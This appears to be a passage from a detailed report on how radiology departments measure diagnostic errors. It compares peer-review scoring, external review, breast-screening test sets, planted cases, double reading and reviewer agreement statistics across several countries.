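Advocates disagree about random sampling. Some of their institutions have dropped it because it takes more time and finds fewer useful cases. Trinh and Itri have each documented this lower yield. Other institutions keep it because it can reveal faults that nobody would otherwise submit, such as inappropriate recommendations for follow-up scans. For departments that keep random checks, Donnelly and colleagues would add a third label, "agree". Counting those agreements would let a department calculate how often random checks find a problem across the whole group, without scoring severity or publishing anyone's name, though it still wouldn't know how many errors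 the reviewers had missed.

### What national bodies have decided

In the United States, departments may choose either approach, and peer learning has spread quickly. In early 2022, Sharpe, Tarrant and colleagues (2023), in *Current State of Peer Learning in Radiology*, emailed 20,850 ACR members. Of the 1,153 who replied, 53% used peer learning and 29% did not. Of the users, 89% felt it supported a better culture of safety and wellness. The reported margin of error of 2.9 percentage points covers only chance variation. About 94% of those invited did not answer, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

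At the start of July 2026, the American College of Radiology's *Next-Generation Peer Review with Peer Learning* still described RADPEER QI, the planned replacement that combines peer review with peer learning, as "launching this summer". The ACR promises a record of learning opportunities and a role for a peer learning leader, but does not say whether it will keep the three-point scale unchanged. Combining the two activities on one platform is hard to reconcile with the argument for separating them, unless the software keeps the learning cases away from the people who evaluate radiologists.

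Canada's professional association has gone further in its guide, where Torres and colleagues wrote that scoring is no longer recommended under peer learning. The association's board reaffirmed the guide in October 2025. Practice varies by province. British Columbia has a provincial peer review system that covers most of its health authorities, while Alberta's quality assurance programme supports peer learning. Ontario requires peer review in independent clinics, which keep the results to themselves and use them mainly for learning. Torres and colleagues acknowledge a long-running tension between provincial audits and the learning programmes that radiologists prefer.

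Ireland's national programme still focuses on measurement. According to Brady, it collects peer review data from hospitals and analyses them centrally to set national benchmarks.

In the United Kingdom, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for radiology events and learning meetings* (2020) advises against scoring in learning meetings, on the grounds that scoring is judgemental, adds nothing to learning and can fuel a culture of blame. Departments should hold at least six such meetings a year, and each radiologist should attend half of them and contribute at least one case. A separate process decides whether a discrepancy was an error and whether the patient is owed an explanation and an apology. This guidance is narrower than the position Donnelly and colleagues described when they wrote that the "British Radiology Society" had found numerical scoring to be of no value and had abandoned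 it. They appear to have meant the college, since they cite an article by Nicola Strickland, one of its former presidents.

*Standards for Radiology Events and Learning Meetings (REALMs)* (2026), a consultation draft from the Royal College of Radiologists, proposes a stricter separation. Departments would never score or grade cases or record the meetings, and they would refuse requests to use meeting records in investigations or performance management. The person who leads the meetings could not also be the department's governance lead.

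The college suggests a looser arrangement for AI tools, in which the person who collects learning cases about a tool, such as findings it missed, may also lead audits of the tool and recommend suspending its use.

The draft keeps individual error rates for radiologists but assigns them to governance, the part of hospital management responsible for standards and investigations. Demand for these rates is growing because up to 90% of NHS radiology departments send some scans to outside companies for reporting, and hospitals increasingly expect those companies to supply error rates for each radiologist. The Royal College of Radiologists wants that monitoring to continue outside the learning meetings.

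## The case for independent reviewers and cases with known answers

Other critics want departments to keep measuring errors but doubt that colleagues can do it. One proposal is to have outside radiologists review a random sample of cases. Another is to judge radiologists on cases where a biopsy or follow-up has already shown the correct answer, as breast screening programmes do.

### Reviews by outsiders

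The American Medical Foundation for Peer Review and Education (AMF), a US non-profit, reviews doctors' work for hospitals. Between 2002 and 2008, its panel of experienced academic radiologists checked randomly selected reports by 42 radiologists in five group practices. *Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review*, by Merritt and Baram-Clothier, gives a total of more than 12,600 reports, with 200 to 300 for each radiologist, which is possible only if almost every radiologist had the full 300.

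The reviewers put each discrepancy in one of six classes. Two of these, misses of an apparent finding and gross errors, count as significant. The other four cover minor incidental findings, subtle misses with no effect on care, diagnoses too difficult for a general radiologist, and overdiagnosis. A significant discrepancy roughly corresponds to a 3 or 4 on RADPEER's original scale, since both depend on how easily the radiologist should have seen the finding.

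The panel found significant errors in 3.5% of reports. Rates ranged from 2.5% to 4.21% across departments and from under 1% to over 7% across individuals. They were lowest for ultrasound and ordinary X-rays and highest for body imaging and neuroradiology. The panel also found overcalls, in which the radiologist reports an abnormality that isn't there, in 1% to 2% of reports. RADPEER's scale describes every discrepancy as a missed diagnosis and has no separate score for overcalls.

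Chance explains part of the range in radiologists' error rates. For a radiologist with a true rate of 3.5%, about 19 in 20 samples of 300 reports would contain between 5 and 17 significant errors, or 1.7% to 5.7%. A rate above 7% is hard to explain by chance, but many of the radiologists in the middle may have had the same true rate.

Merritt and Baram-Clothier say their rates are up to ten times those from RADPEER. The multiple is about nine compared with Jackson's rate of 0.4% for scores of 3 or 4, but only about four compared with Borgstede's rate of 0.8%.

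The study is a meeting abstract from 2010 and 2011, marked "publication pending", and it does not report whether the reviewers saw the original reports or knew who wrote them. The AMF also has an interest in the result. It calls itself the leading US consulting agency for hospital peer review, and *Radiology Peer Review*, its page advertising the service, repeats the tenfold comparison. According to the AMF's *The Peer Review Process*, hospitals turn to external review when they face concerns about quality. If these five practices came to the AMF for that reason, their radiologists may have made more errors than most.

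The abstract says its rates agree with those of earlier external reviews. Siegle's earlier series, from 1998, had a similar rate of 3.0%, far above the other published rates for scores of 3 or 4. E. M. Baram, the second author on Siegle's paper, is probably the same person as Evelyn Baram-Clothier, so the two results may not be independent.

Blinded review can also produce a low error rate. PSQH's *Radiology* (2012), an article by the chief quality officer of a national radiology company, describes a radiologist whose group reviewed more than 1,400 of his cases in a year. The group chose the cases at random, reviewed them double-blind, and found clinically significant errors in 0.9%. One review caught bleeding in the brain 48 hours after he had reported the scan as negative, in time for doctors to stop a blood-thinning drug. The article presents him as better than most, so his rate is weak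 evidence about radiologists in general.

### Central programmes in Moscow and Ireland

Moscow's health department has tried outside review on a much larger scale. *Telemedicine-based system for quality management and peer review in radiology* (Morozov, Guseva and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that collects scans from 75 municipal outpatient hospitals. Over about a year from August 2016, the network randomly selected 23,199 of 380,515 CT and MRI studies for review by remote experts. When one expert recorded a significant discrepancy, a second checked it, and a third settled any dispute.

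The experts found clinically significant discrepancies, those that could affect treatment or quality of life, in 6% of studies and insignificant ones in another 19%. Studies received extra opinions only if the first expert judged a discrepancy significant, so the extra opinions protect radiologists from false alarms but do less to catch errors that the first expert overlooked.

Morozov and colleagues report that the significant rate fell from 6.4% in the third quarter of 2016 to 2.8% a year later. They credit specialist consultations and online courses aimed at weaknesses the reviews had found. Their counts imply about 1,000 reviews in the first of those quarters and 3,700 in the last. For the whole period to average 6%, the roughly 18,500 reviews in between must also have had a rate of about 6% or more. The improvement therefore came late and suddenly, which could reflect learning or a change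 in the reviewers or the mix of scans. The study has no comparison group, and its authors run the system.

A more useful result for a department with limited training time is that 11% of radiologists and 17% of technicians accounted for 90% of the studies with faults. Finding this required keeping figures for each person.

In Ireland's national programme, local radiologists do the reviewing. Each department can compare its results with the national aggregate, according to the Royal College of Physicians of Ireland's *National Radiology Quality Improvement Programme*. The comparison depends on how strict the local reviewers are, so a department with lenient reviewers will look better than the country as a whole. The programme's published descriptions explain how the data flow but give no discrepancy rates to compare with those from Moscow or the AMF.

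### How later cancers grade a reading

An outside expert's review is still an opinion, but in breast screening the patient's later history can show whether the radiologist was right. A radiologist looks at a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. If a registry later links the mammogram to a cancer diagnosis, or to the lack of one, auditors can grade that decision without asking another radiologist.

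In *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017) linked 373,058 mammograms read by 83 US radiologists to later cancer diagnoses. A mammogram counted as a cancer case if doctors diagnosed breast cancer within 12 months and before the next screen. On average, the radiologists recalled 87% of the women with cancer (sensitivity) and correctly cleared 91% of the women without it (specificity). Individual sensitivity ranged from 65% to 100%. Barlow, Chi and colleagues had earlier done the same in *Accuracy of screening mammography interpretation by characteristics of radiologists*, using 469,512 mammograms read by 124 radiologists between 1996 and 2001.

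The 12-month rule is a convention and can misclassify a reading. A fast-growing cancer that was not yet visible counts as a miss, while a visible one that doctors diagnose in month 14 counts as a correct pass.

Cancer is also so rare that each radiologist's results accumulate slowly and remain imprecise. Only 58 of the 83 radiologists had read at least ten mammograms with cancer in the previous three years, and those 58 averaged 26. For a radiologist who caught 87% of 26 cancers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 95%, a range that includes both poor and excellent readers.

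Programmes therefore also track figures that arrive sooner. The recall rate is the share of women called back, and the cancer detection rate is the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened, but neither is a full substitute. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2012) warn in *Assessing reader performance in radiology, an imperfect science* that programmes use the recall rate in place of specificity, although it is not always an accurate measure of specificity. A reader with a low recall rate may be good at recognising harmless findings, or may be missing cancers.

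Double reading provides another early check. In New South Wales, Australia, two readers interpret each mammogram independently, and if only one catches a cancer, the miss counts against the other. But Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) note in *Screening Mammography* that the state's audit does not count a cancer as missed if both readers cleared the mammogram, even when the next round of screening finds it. The audit therefore leaves out the misses that delayed treatment most.

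### Testing every reader on the same cases

A test set avoids waiting for outcomes because it uses old mammograms whose outcomes the organisers already know. The UK's scheme, PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening), is compulsory for everyone who reads mammograms for the national screening programme. *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) describes sets of 60 cases, available twice a year, that mix difficult cancers with normal and benign cases.

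At about seven cancers per 1,000 women, a reader would have to read nearly 2,900 ordinary mammograms to see 20 cancers. A test set can present 20 cancers in one sitting. Because everyone reads the same cases, nobody scores worse for having had harder patients.

The organisers can also use a set to address a particular fault. In October 2021, when unnecessary recalls were rising, they offered an optional set to help readers recognise features that do not need further tests, and 409 readers took it.

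The scores separate groups that ought to differ. Chen (2016), in *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers*, compared 59 newcomers with 726 experienced readers on the same cases. The newcomers detected 72% of the cancers and the experienced readers 86%. The abstract says that newcomers were also worse at clearing women without cancer, but by its figures they were slightly better, at 85.9% against 83.6%. If the figures are right, newcomers' greater reluctance to recall anyone may explain some of the gap in detection.

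Known answers also make it possible to score people and software on the same scale. ecancer's *AI performs comparably to human readers of mammograms* describes a study that gave an AI system two PERFORMS sets, 120 mammograms in all, and compared its scores with those of 552 human readers.

### Do test scores predict clinical work?

Chen and colleagues write that PERFORMS accurately reflects real-life performance. Other researchers have published weaker correlations than this claim suggests. A correlation of 0 means that test scores and clinical results are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise together perfectly.

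| Study | Readers | Test set | Correlation between test and clinical results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rutter and Taplin | 27 in the US | 113 cases, 30 with cancer | Specificity 0.41; no evidence of a correlation for sensitivity |
| Scott and colleagues | 39 in the UK | PERFORMS | 0.29 to 0.41 on several measures |
| Miglioretti and colleagues | 83 in the US | About 110 cases, 15 with cancer (harder sets) | Sensitivity 0.46; specificity 0.24 |
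| Miglioretti and colleagues | 83 in the US | 109 cases, 30 with cancer | Close to zero |

Miglioretti and colleagues randomly assigned the 83 radiologists to one of four test sets, and 48 of them took a fifth two years later. Their paper also summarises the two older studies. Even the highest correlation they found, 0.46, means that test scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in clinical rank. The scores matched clinical performance more closely for the group than for individuals. Test-takers caught 72% to 83% of the cancers, depending on the set, and the radiologists who originally read the same mammograms in the clinic caught 73% to 83%.

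Some of the mismatch comes from the readers' own inconsistency. In their 2013 study, Soh and colleagues had ten expert readers each reinterpret about 200 mammograms that they had previously reported in the clinic. Agreement between the clinical and test readings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.69 to 0.73. When W compares only two readings, 0.5 means no relationship, so these values correspond to ordinary correlations of about 0.38 to 0.46. Five other experts who read one set twice under identical test conditions reached only 0.77, a correlation of about 0.54. No test could closely predict the clinical decisions of readers who are this inconsistent.

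Researchers also disagree about whether people perform better or worse in tests than in the clinic. Soh and colleagues found somewhat higher overall performance in the test, probably because readers caught more cancers. *The "laboratory" effect* (2008) found that nine experienced radiologists performed better in the clinic and differed less from one another there. A programme therefore can't use a standard correction to convert a test score into a clinical error rate.

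A test may still help readers improve. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* followed the detection rates of 41 readers around the year they first took a test set. Readers with higher test sensitivity later had larger gains in cancer detection (a correlation of 0.69), while those with higher test specificity had smaller gains (−0.53). Perhaps the readers most willing to recall women on the test became more willing to do so at work, which would find more cancers but also cause more false alarms.

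On the whole, the evidence supports using a very low test score as a reason to look more closely at a reader's work, but not using scores to rank competent readers.

### Hiding known cases in ordinary work

Radiologists taking a test know that it is a test and expect to see many cancers. Organisers can avoid both problems by seeding a few cases with known answers among ordinary ones, without telling the radiologists which they are.

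In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a large academic hospital's screening service over nine months. The planted cases had fictitious names and identity numbers, and they raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, and each planted case went to one of them. None reported recognising a planted case. The system revealed that a case was planted only if the radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report.

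In the clinic, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in a test session and missed 12% of the cancers. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six radiologists found the same seven, and at least one found each of the other eight. False alarms were more common in the test, at 27% compared with 20%, though that difference could be due to chance.

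Evans and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to rarity. People searching for something rare tend to stop looking sooner and to dismiss doubtful signs. The two sessions also differed in setting, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of rarity. But it shows that a test full of cancers can overstate how many the same group would catch at work. The 30% is not the hospital's usual miss rate, because some of the planted cancers came from mammograms that another radiologist had already read as normal.

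Evans and colleagues suggest making the method a routine audit. In their study, the planted cases tested the radiologists who made the first reading. A department could also test its peer reviewers by planting finished reports with known errors.

Suppose a department plants 50 reports with errors and 50 sound ones over a year. If reviewers flag 35 of the flawed reports and 2 of the sound ones, their sensitivity is 70% and their specificity is 96%. Ordinary peer review doesn't measure either, and the department needs both to correct its reported error rate for reviewers' mistakes. With only 50 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity would run from about 56% to 81%. That is precise enough to tell whether reviewers as a group catch most errors or few, but each reviewer would see too few cases to be judged individually.

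Planting more cases would narrow the interval, but it could also change how reviewers behave. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* used a simulated screening task to test whether inserting many fake targets would help people find real ones. In the second of its two experiments, participants found more targets but raised almost three times as many false alarms. To measure ordinary reviewing, a department has to plant cases slowly, as the hospital did over nine months.

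Planting cases is also fiddly. Evans and colleagues had to invent patient details, attach a plausible history and earlier images to each case, and block it from official interpretation.

### Scans that nobody can grade

Mammography suits these methods because radiologists are screening for one disease, cancer, and a biopsy can usually show whether the woman has it. An abdominal CT report may describe a dozen findings in several organs, and pathologists will never check most of those findings. A panel of experts would have to supply the known answers for them.

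Even breast researchers need expert panels for some purposes. Miglioretti and colleagues had three senior specialists read each test mammogram without knowing whether the woman had cancer, because recalling a woman who turns out to be healthy can still be the right decision. They accepted any verdict that at least two of the specialists shared and settled the rest at a meeting. A department could do the same for CT, but each answer would take three experts' time and again depend on agreement between radiologists.

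A cheaper source is the small number of errors that later evidence has proved. If a November scan shows a nodule that radiologist A missed in March, and a December biopsy confirms that it was a cancer, the department can plant the March report for other reviewers and withhold the November scan. But this collection includes only errors that somebody eventually discovered. Reviewers may catch those more often than errors that never come to light, which would make the measured sensitivity too high.

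## How far reported rates fall below independent measurements

A department can test its reported rate without planting known errors. It can change how colleagues review cases and see whether the rate changes, or ask other radiologists to re-read the scans. Both tests usually produce higher rates than routine peer review, but the results range from 0.1% to 32%, largely because researchers have measured different things.

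### A fivefold rise in one department

The best evidence from a single department comes from *Integration of Peer Review in PACS Results in a Marked Increase*. Yacoub, Obara and Bova (2019) compared peer review at Loyola University Medical Center in Illinois in the four months before and after it introduced a new review tool. PACS (picture archiving and communication system) is the software radiologists use to store and view scans.

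Before the change, radiologists entered their scores on the RADPEER website. The new tool ran inside PACS and prompted them at random to review an earlier scan they were using for comparison. It also removed the original radiologist's name from the report, but reviewers could still read the report, so the review was only partly blinded.

For the 24 radiologists who adopted the tool, the average individual rate of significant discrepancies rose from 0.19% to 0.93% (p = 0.01). Yacoub and colleagues counted a discrepancy as significant if it scored 2b or higher, which includes understandable misses that are likely to matter clinically and all misses that radiologists should usually avoid. Another 14 radiologists stayed with the website and reported no significant discrepancies in either period.

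The reviewers scored old reports, most of them presumably written before the tool arrived, so the tool can't have changed how many errors the reports contained. The earlier rate of 0.19% must have depended heavily on how the department ran its reviews.

Radiology Business' *Integrating peer review into PACS helps boost radiologists’ ability to find discrepancies* lists the researchers' three possible explanations for the higher rate: the tool needed far fewer mouse clicks, random prompts stopped radiologists from picking their own cases, and hiding the name reduced bias. Each would point to a different fault in the old system. Reviewers may have noticed discrepancies and not bothered to record them, chosen easy cases, or gone easy on colleagues they knew. The same radiologists got all three changes at once, so the study can't show which one raised the rate. To find out, the hospital would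 have had to introduce the changes one at a time, or give different versions of the tool to different groups.

As at Loyola, software at the Alberta clinics chose cases at random and presented them at the workstation, yet O'Keeffe and colleagues found significant discrepancies in only 0.42% of reviews. Hiding the name may explain Loyola's higher rate. But the Alberta figure excludes understandable misses, even those likely to matter clinically, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

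The 14 radiologists who kept the website are a poor comparison group because they worked in mammography, nuclear medicine and interventional radiology (procedures guided by imaging), while the adopters read musculoskeletal, body and brain scans. The adopters' average of 0.93% had a standard deviation of 1.45 percentage points, which suggests that a few reviewers reported many discrepancies and others reported few or none. The researchers did not compare the extra discrepancies with a reference standard, so some may have been false alarms.

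### Why blind re-reading gives such high rates

A 2010 study by Abujudeh and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital, which Brady summarises, is at the other extreme. Three experienced abdominal radiologists each re-read 60 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, 30 that they had reported themselves and 30 that others had reported, without seeing the original reports. Their new readings differed in a major way from other radiologists' reports in 26% of cases and from their own in 32%. In a study this small, chance could explain the gap between the two figures.

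Both figures measure how often two readings disagree, and either reading could be the wrong one, so they are not error rates. Suppose every scan has a yes-or-no answer, and each reading has a 15% chance of being wrong, independently of the other. The two readings differ when exactly one is wrong, which happens in 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 25.5% of cases. A disagreement rate of 26% is therefore compatible with an error rate of about 15%.

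In Robinson's 1999 study of emergency X-rays, cited in Brady's review, pairs of observers had major disagreements in 5–9% of cases, from which the study estimated an error rate of 3–6% per observer. This method can underestimate errors because radiologists tend to miss the same difficult findings, and a finding that both observers miss doesn't produce a disagreement.

Äijö and colleagues used a computer simulation to find how much reviewers' own mistakes distort the measured error rate. They gave 100 simulated radiologists a true error rate of 17% and had one reviewer check 90 examinations by each. The reviewers' error rates were between 13% and 22%. Counting every disagreement as the original radiologist's error overstated the true rate by a median of 9.4 percentage points, giving a measured rate of about 26%. Using the majority verdict of three reviewers reduced the overstatement to about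 3 points.

In the simulation, the original radiologist was often right when the reviewer disagreed. Among scans that the original radiologist called normal and the reviewer called moderately abnormal, the reviewer was right 60% of the time and the original radiologist 34%. In the other 6%, the abnormality was severe and both were wrong. Half of the simulated scans contained an abnormality, and radiologists had to grade its severity, so borderline judgements were common. The overstatement would be smaller for findings that are easier to judge.

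### What second readers change in practice

Many hospitals have a senior radiologist check reports that a colleague wrote overnight. These checks produce large samples of real work, although the first reader is often a resident, a doctor still training in radiology.

At Greifswald University Hospital in Germany, on-call radiologists wrote preliminary CT reports at night and on weekends, some of them for eight smaller hospitals. A senior radiologist corrected each report on the next working day. In *The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks*, Storjohann, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) found discrepancies in 1,215 of 7,209 reports (17%) and clinically important ones in 433 (6%). Residents had written 69% of the reports. The true rate of clinically important discrepancies may be higher, because the researchers excluded 255 reports that someone had edited in unclear circumstances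 before the check, and some of those edits may have corrected errors.

Overnight reports in Nottingham, England, had a similar rate. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) examined 993 CT and MRI reports that residents wrote over three weeks in 2022. Consultants, who are fully qualified specialists, reviewed the reports the next morning and found discrepancies in 144 (14.5%). In 56 (5.6%), the discrepancy could have altered the patient's treatment. Eighteen of these (1.8% of all reports) were major, meaning the resident missed a critical finding that might affect the patient's long-term outcome. In 45 of the 56, the resident had not mentioned the finding at all. More senior residents did not have a significantly lower discrepancy rate, though they may have taken on harder scans.

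Dean and colleagues checked the discrepant cases two years later and found no documented harm, even among the major ones. They suggest that the morning review may have caught the problems in time. One resident, who had not written any of the reports, graded each discrepancy's severity, so the split between minor and major depends on that person's judgement.

*Understanding Radiology Discrepancies*, a third study of trainees, used RADPEER's own scale to compare trainees' provisional reports on 1,250 CT scans with consultants' final reports. About 3% of the provisional reports received a 3b, the most serious score. In routine RADPEER series, only 0.2–0.8% of reports receive a 3 or 4, even though those scores also cover avoidable misses with little clinical importance. Some of the difference must come from the trainees' inexperience.

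The largest blinded check of fully qualified radiologists is a UK audit by Howlett, Drinkwater and colleagues (2017), *The accuracy of interpretation of emergency abdominal CT in adult patients*. It covered 4,931 patients from 109 hospital departments who had abdominal pain not caused by an injury. The organisers told a consultant at each hospital to read the images before looking at the original report or its author's name. The audit classed a discrepancy as major if it changed, or could have changed, the diagnosis or treatment.

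The auditors found major discrepancies in 3.1% of reports by the hospital's consultants, 4.6% of those by trainees and 8.7% of those by radiologists working remotely for outside companies. The 8.7% figure comes from only 391 reports, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 13.1%.

Some of the patients had surgery, so the audit could be checked against what the surgeon found. Among these patients, the auditors found major discrepancies in 3.9% of the hospital consultants' reports, but 11.1% of the reports did not match the surgeon's findings. Some of those mismatches would have involved disease that CT can't show. Others may have been errors that the auditor and the original radiologist both made, which re-reading the scans can't detect.

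Norwegian consultants often ask a colleague for a second reading before they finish a report. Lauritzen, Andersen and colleagues (2016), in *Radiologist-initiated double reading of abdominal CT*, studied 1,071 such cases at five hospitals and asked experienced surgeons to rate the changes to the reports. The surgeons considered the changes clinically important in 146 cases (14%). Three were critical and needed immediate action, 35 would change treatment, and 108 required further investigation.

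*Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, 2024) found a lower rate. Software compared 25,104 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals with the radiologists' reports and flagged 5,289 possible discrepancies. A radiologist employed by the software company judged that 47 were clinically relevant misses, and the hospitals' radiologists confirmed 35, or 0.1% of all X-rays. This is a minimum, because the software looked for only seven kinds of finding and the company's radiologist spent an average of about three seconds on each flagged case.

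### The measurements side by side

| Study | Design and readers | Hidden from the reviewer | Cases | What counted as significant | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacoub and colleagues, new tool | Routine review of colleagues' earlier reports | Original radiologist's name | Musculoskeletal, body and brain scans | RADPEER score of 2b or higher | 0.93% |
| Abujudeh, in Brady | Experiment; specialists re-read colleagues' scans and their own | Original report | 60 abdominal and pelvic CTs | Major discrepancy | 26% (colleagues), 32% (own) |
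| Howlett and colleagues | Retrospective audit; consultants checked reports by consultants at the same hospital | Report and author, during the first look | Emergency abdominal CT | Actual or possible change in diagnosis or treatment | 3.1% |
| Lauritzen and colleagues | Second reading by a consultant, at the first consultant's request | Nothing | Abdominal CT of surgical patients | Further investigation, changed treatment or immediate action | 14% |
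| Storjohann and colleagues | Next-day check by senior radiologists, mostly of residents' reports | Nothing | Emergency CT | Clinically important change, such as adding a missed fracture | 6% |
| Dean and colleagues | Next-morning check of residents' reports by consultants | Nothing | Overnight CT and MRI | Could have altered treatment | 5.6% |
| Topff and colleagues | Software check of finished reports, confirmed by radiologists | Earlier scans, from the first radiologist to check | Chest X-rays | Miss that could change care and harm the patient | 0.1% |

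Peter Lauritzen, who led the Norwegian study, attributes the variation in published rates to differences in setting, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Norwegians put spotlight on double reading*. Some researchers study peer review of old reports, while others study blinded screening or the checking of trainees.

The share of reports that contain a miss depends partly on how many patients are ill. If a radiologist overlooks one in ten serious findings, 0.5% of reports will contain a miss when 5% of patients have such a finding, and 4% will when 40% of patients do. Emergency scans of people with severe abdominal pain show more disease than routine outpatient scans. The Norwegian sample probably also had more difficult cases than usual, because the first radiologist chose which ones needed a second opinion.

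A specialist who checks a trainee's work will find errors that another trainee might also have made. The reviewer's expertise also affects how many discrepancies are found when the first readers are fully qualified. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) describes a study of 1,303 body CT reports by radiologists who did not specialise in that area. Reviewers who worked mainly in abdominal imaging found major discrepancies in 4.4% of the reports they checked, while those who worked in it only part of the time found them in 2.0%.

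A resident writing a preliminary report may leave out details that belong in a final report, knowing that a consultant will read the scan in the morning. The consultant's additions then count as discrepancies. RADPEER reviews reports that a radiologist has already signed as final, and many of these have already been checked in this way.

The rate depends on how serious a change must be to count. In the Norwegian study, the second reader changed the clinical content of 37% of reports. The rate is 14% if only clinically important changes count, 3.5% if the changes must affect treatment or need immediate action, and 0.3% if they must be critical. Lauritzen told AuntMinnieEurope (*Can double reading ever be viable in daily practice?*, 2016) that the changes calling for further investigation typically reflected differences in judgement, not clear errors. Without them, the Norwegian rate is close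 to the UK audit's 3.1%.

A reviewer who reads the first report may accept its conclusion too easily. Geijer and Geijer cite an earlier review of CT studies that found a major discrepancy rate of 2.4%, and a lower rate when the second reader could see the first report. Knowing the patient's later diagnosis has the opposite effect, making reviewers more likely to see an error. In a 1993 mammography study that Brady cites, reviewers looked at the earlier mammograms of women who later had breast cancer. They saw signs of cancer in 41% when they didn't know the outcome and in 75% when they did.

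### A range for the shortfall

Geijer and Geijer reviewed 46 studies of double reading, in which the rate of significant discrepancies ranged from 0.4% to 22%. They did not pool the results because the studies defined a significant discrepancy so differently. For the same reason, it would not make sense to average the rates in the table. A fair comparison with routine peer review needs studies in which qualified radiologists did ordinary clinical work and only discrepancies large enough to matter were counted.

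Several studies in their review come close:

- In a 2016 US study, groups of radiologists reviewed 11,222 randomly chosen CT, MRI and ultrasound examinations and agreed that 2.7% of the reports should change.
- Neuroradiologists who re-read 1,000 of their colleagues' cases in 2012 found clinically significant discrepancies in 2%.
- A panel that reviewed 694 abdominal CT scans in 1997 found clinically significant errors in 2.7%.
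- Two radiologists who independently reported 3,779 emergency scans in a 2017 study produced an error rate of 3.8%.

The rates from the UK audit (3.1% for hospital consultants) and from the external review reported by Merritt and Baram-Clothier (3.5%) are also between 2% and 4%. Moscow's outside experts found a higher rate of 6% over their first year, though it had fallen to 2.8% by the end.

Routine scoring usually gives rates between about 0.4% and 0.8% for scores of 3 or 4. These are lower than the independent readers' rates by a factor of between 2.5 (0.8% against 2%) and 10 (0.4% against 4%). The independent readers will have raised some false alarms, which would make the real shortfall smaller. In one neuroradiology study that Geijer and Geijer cite, the second reading was more accurate than the first in 84% of the cases that had a reference standard. Applying that figure lowers the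 bottom of the range to a factor of about 2. The top could also be lower, but errors that both readers miss would make the real shortfall larger, as the surgical results in the UK audit suggest.

For qualified radiologists who mainly read CT and MRI, it is therefore reasonable to assume that independent review would find two to ten times as many significant discrepancies as routine scoring does. Loyola's fivefold rise is within this range, although even its new rate of 0.93% is below what most independent reviewers find. The factor could be larger, between 10 and 20, at the children's hospital that reported a rate of only 0.2%, but none of the independent measurements covers a similar mix of patients.

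The evidence on plain X-rays is too inconsistent to support a range. Topff and colleagues confirmed relevant misses in 0.1% of chest X-rays, while Robinson estimated that each observer made errors in 3–6% of emergency X-rays.

A department that records significant discrepancies in 0.4% of its CT and MRI reports should plan for a true rate between 0.8% and 4%. It should not multiply each radiologist's recorded rate by the same factor, because that rate may be close to the true one if the reviewers were strict but far below it if they were lenient.

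## Whether reviewers agree on what counts as an error

A department can adjust for strict and lenient reviewers only if it knows how differently they judge the same case. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings*, 21 specialists scored 25 known discrepancies and agreed only slightly more than expected by chance.

Bender and colleagues gave specialists the images, the reason for each scan and a description of the discrepancy, but withheld the original reports and the radiologists' names. The specialists only had to choose a score on RADPEER's original four-point scale, not find the discrepancies themselves. In 20 of the 25 cases, they disagreed about whether there was a discrepancy at all.

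Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.11 on the full scale (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.16). When the researchers merged the scores into two groups, 1–2 and 3–4, kappa was 0.20 (0.13 to 0.27). They chose these groups because practices commonly send only cases scored 3 or 4 for further review. Agreement did not differ significantly in subgroup analyses of the subspecialists.

### What a kappa of 0.20 means

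Kappa compares how often raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz et al., 2026) works through an example from veterinary medicine. Two examiners looked at the left eyes of 60 dogs and judged whether each dog was fit to breed. Both passed 52 dogs, both failed one, and they disagreed about seven, so they agreed on 88%. But one examiner passed 97% of the dogs and the other 88%, and two people who passed dogs at random at those rates would agree 86% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.883 − 0.858) ÷ (1 − 0.858), or 0.18.

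Kowalska and colleagues then changed the data so that both examiners passed 27 dogs and both failed 26, but still disagreed about seven. Chance agreement fell to 50%, and kappa rose to 0.77.

The calculation uses agreement across all 210 pairs of the 21 raters. If half of the specialists' scores were 3 or 4, a kappa of 0.20 would mean that two specialists agreed about 60% of the time on whether a case needed further review, against 50% by chance. If only a fifth of the scores were 3 or 4, they would have agreed about 74% of the time, against 68% by chance.

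The choice of cases probably lowered kappa. A database of known discrepancies contains few of the ordinary reports that every reviewer would pass, which are the easiest to agree on. In the invented example below, two reviewers each flag half of 25 known discrepancies and reach the same verdict on 60% of them. The other rows add sound reports without changing how the reviewers judge the discrepancies.

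| Reports reviewed | Same verdict | Chance that the second reviewer also flags a report the first flagged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 known discrepancies | 60% | 60% | 0.20 |
| The same 25, plus 25 sound reports that both reviewers pass | 80% | 60% | 0.47 |
| The same 25, plus 975 sound reports, of which each reviewer wrongly flags 1% | 97% | 34% | 0.33 |

A department that audited the 1,000 reports in the last row could truthfully claim 97% agreement between its two reviewers, even though a report flagged by one would have only a one-in-three chance of being flagged by the other.

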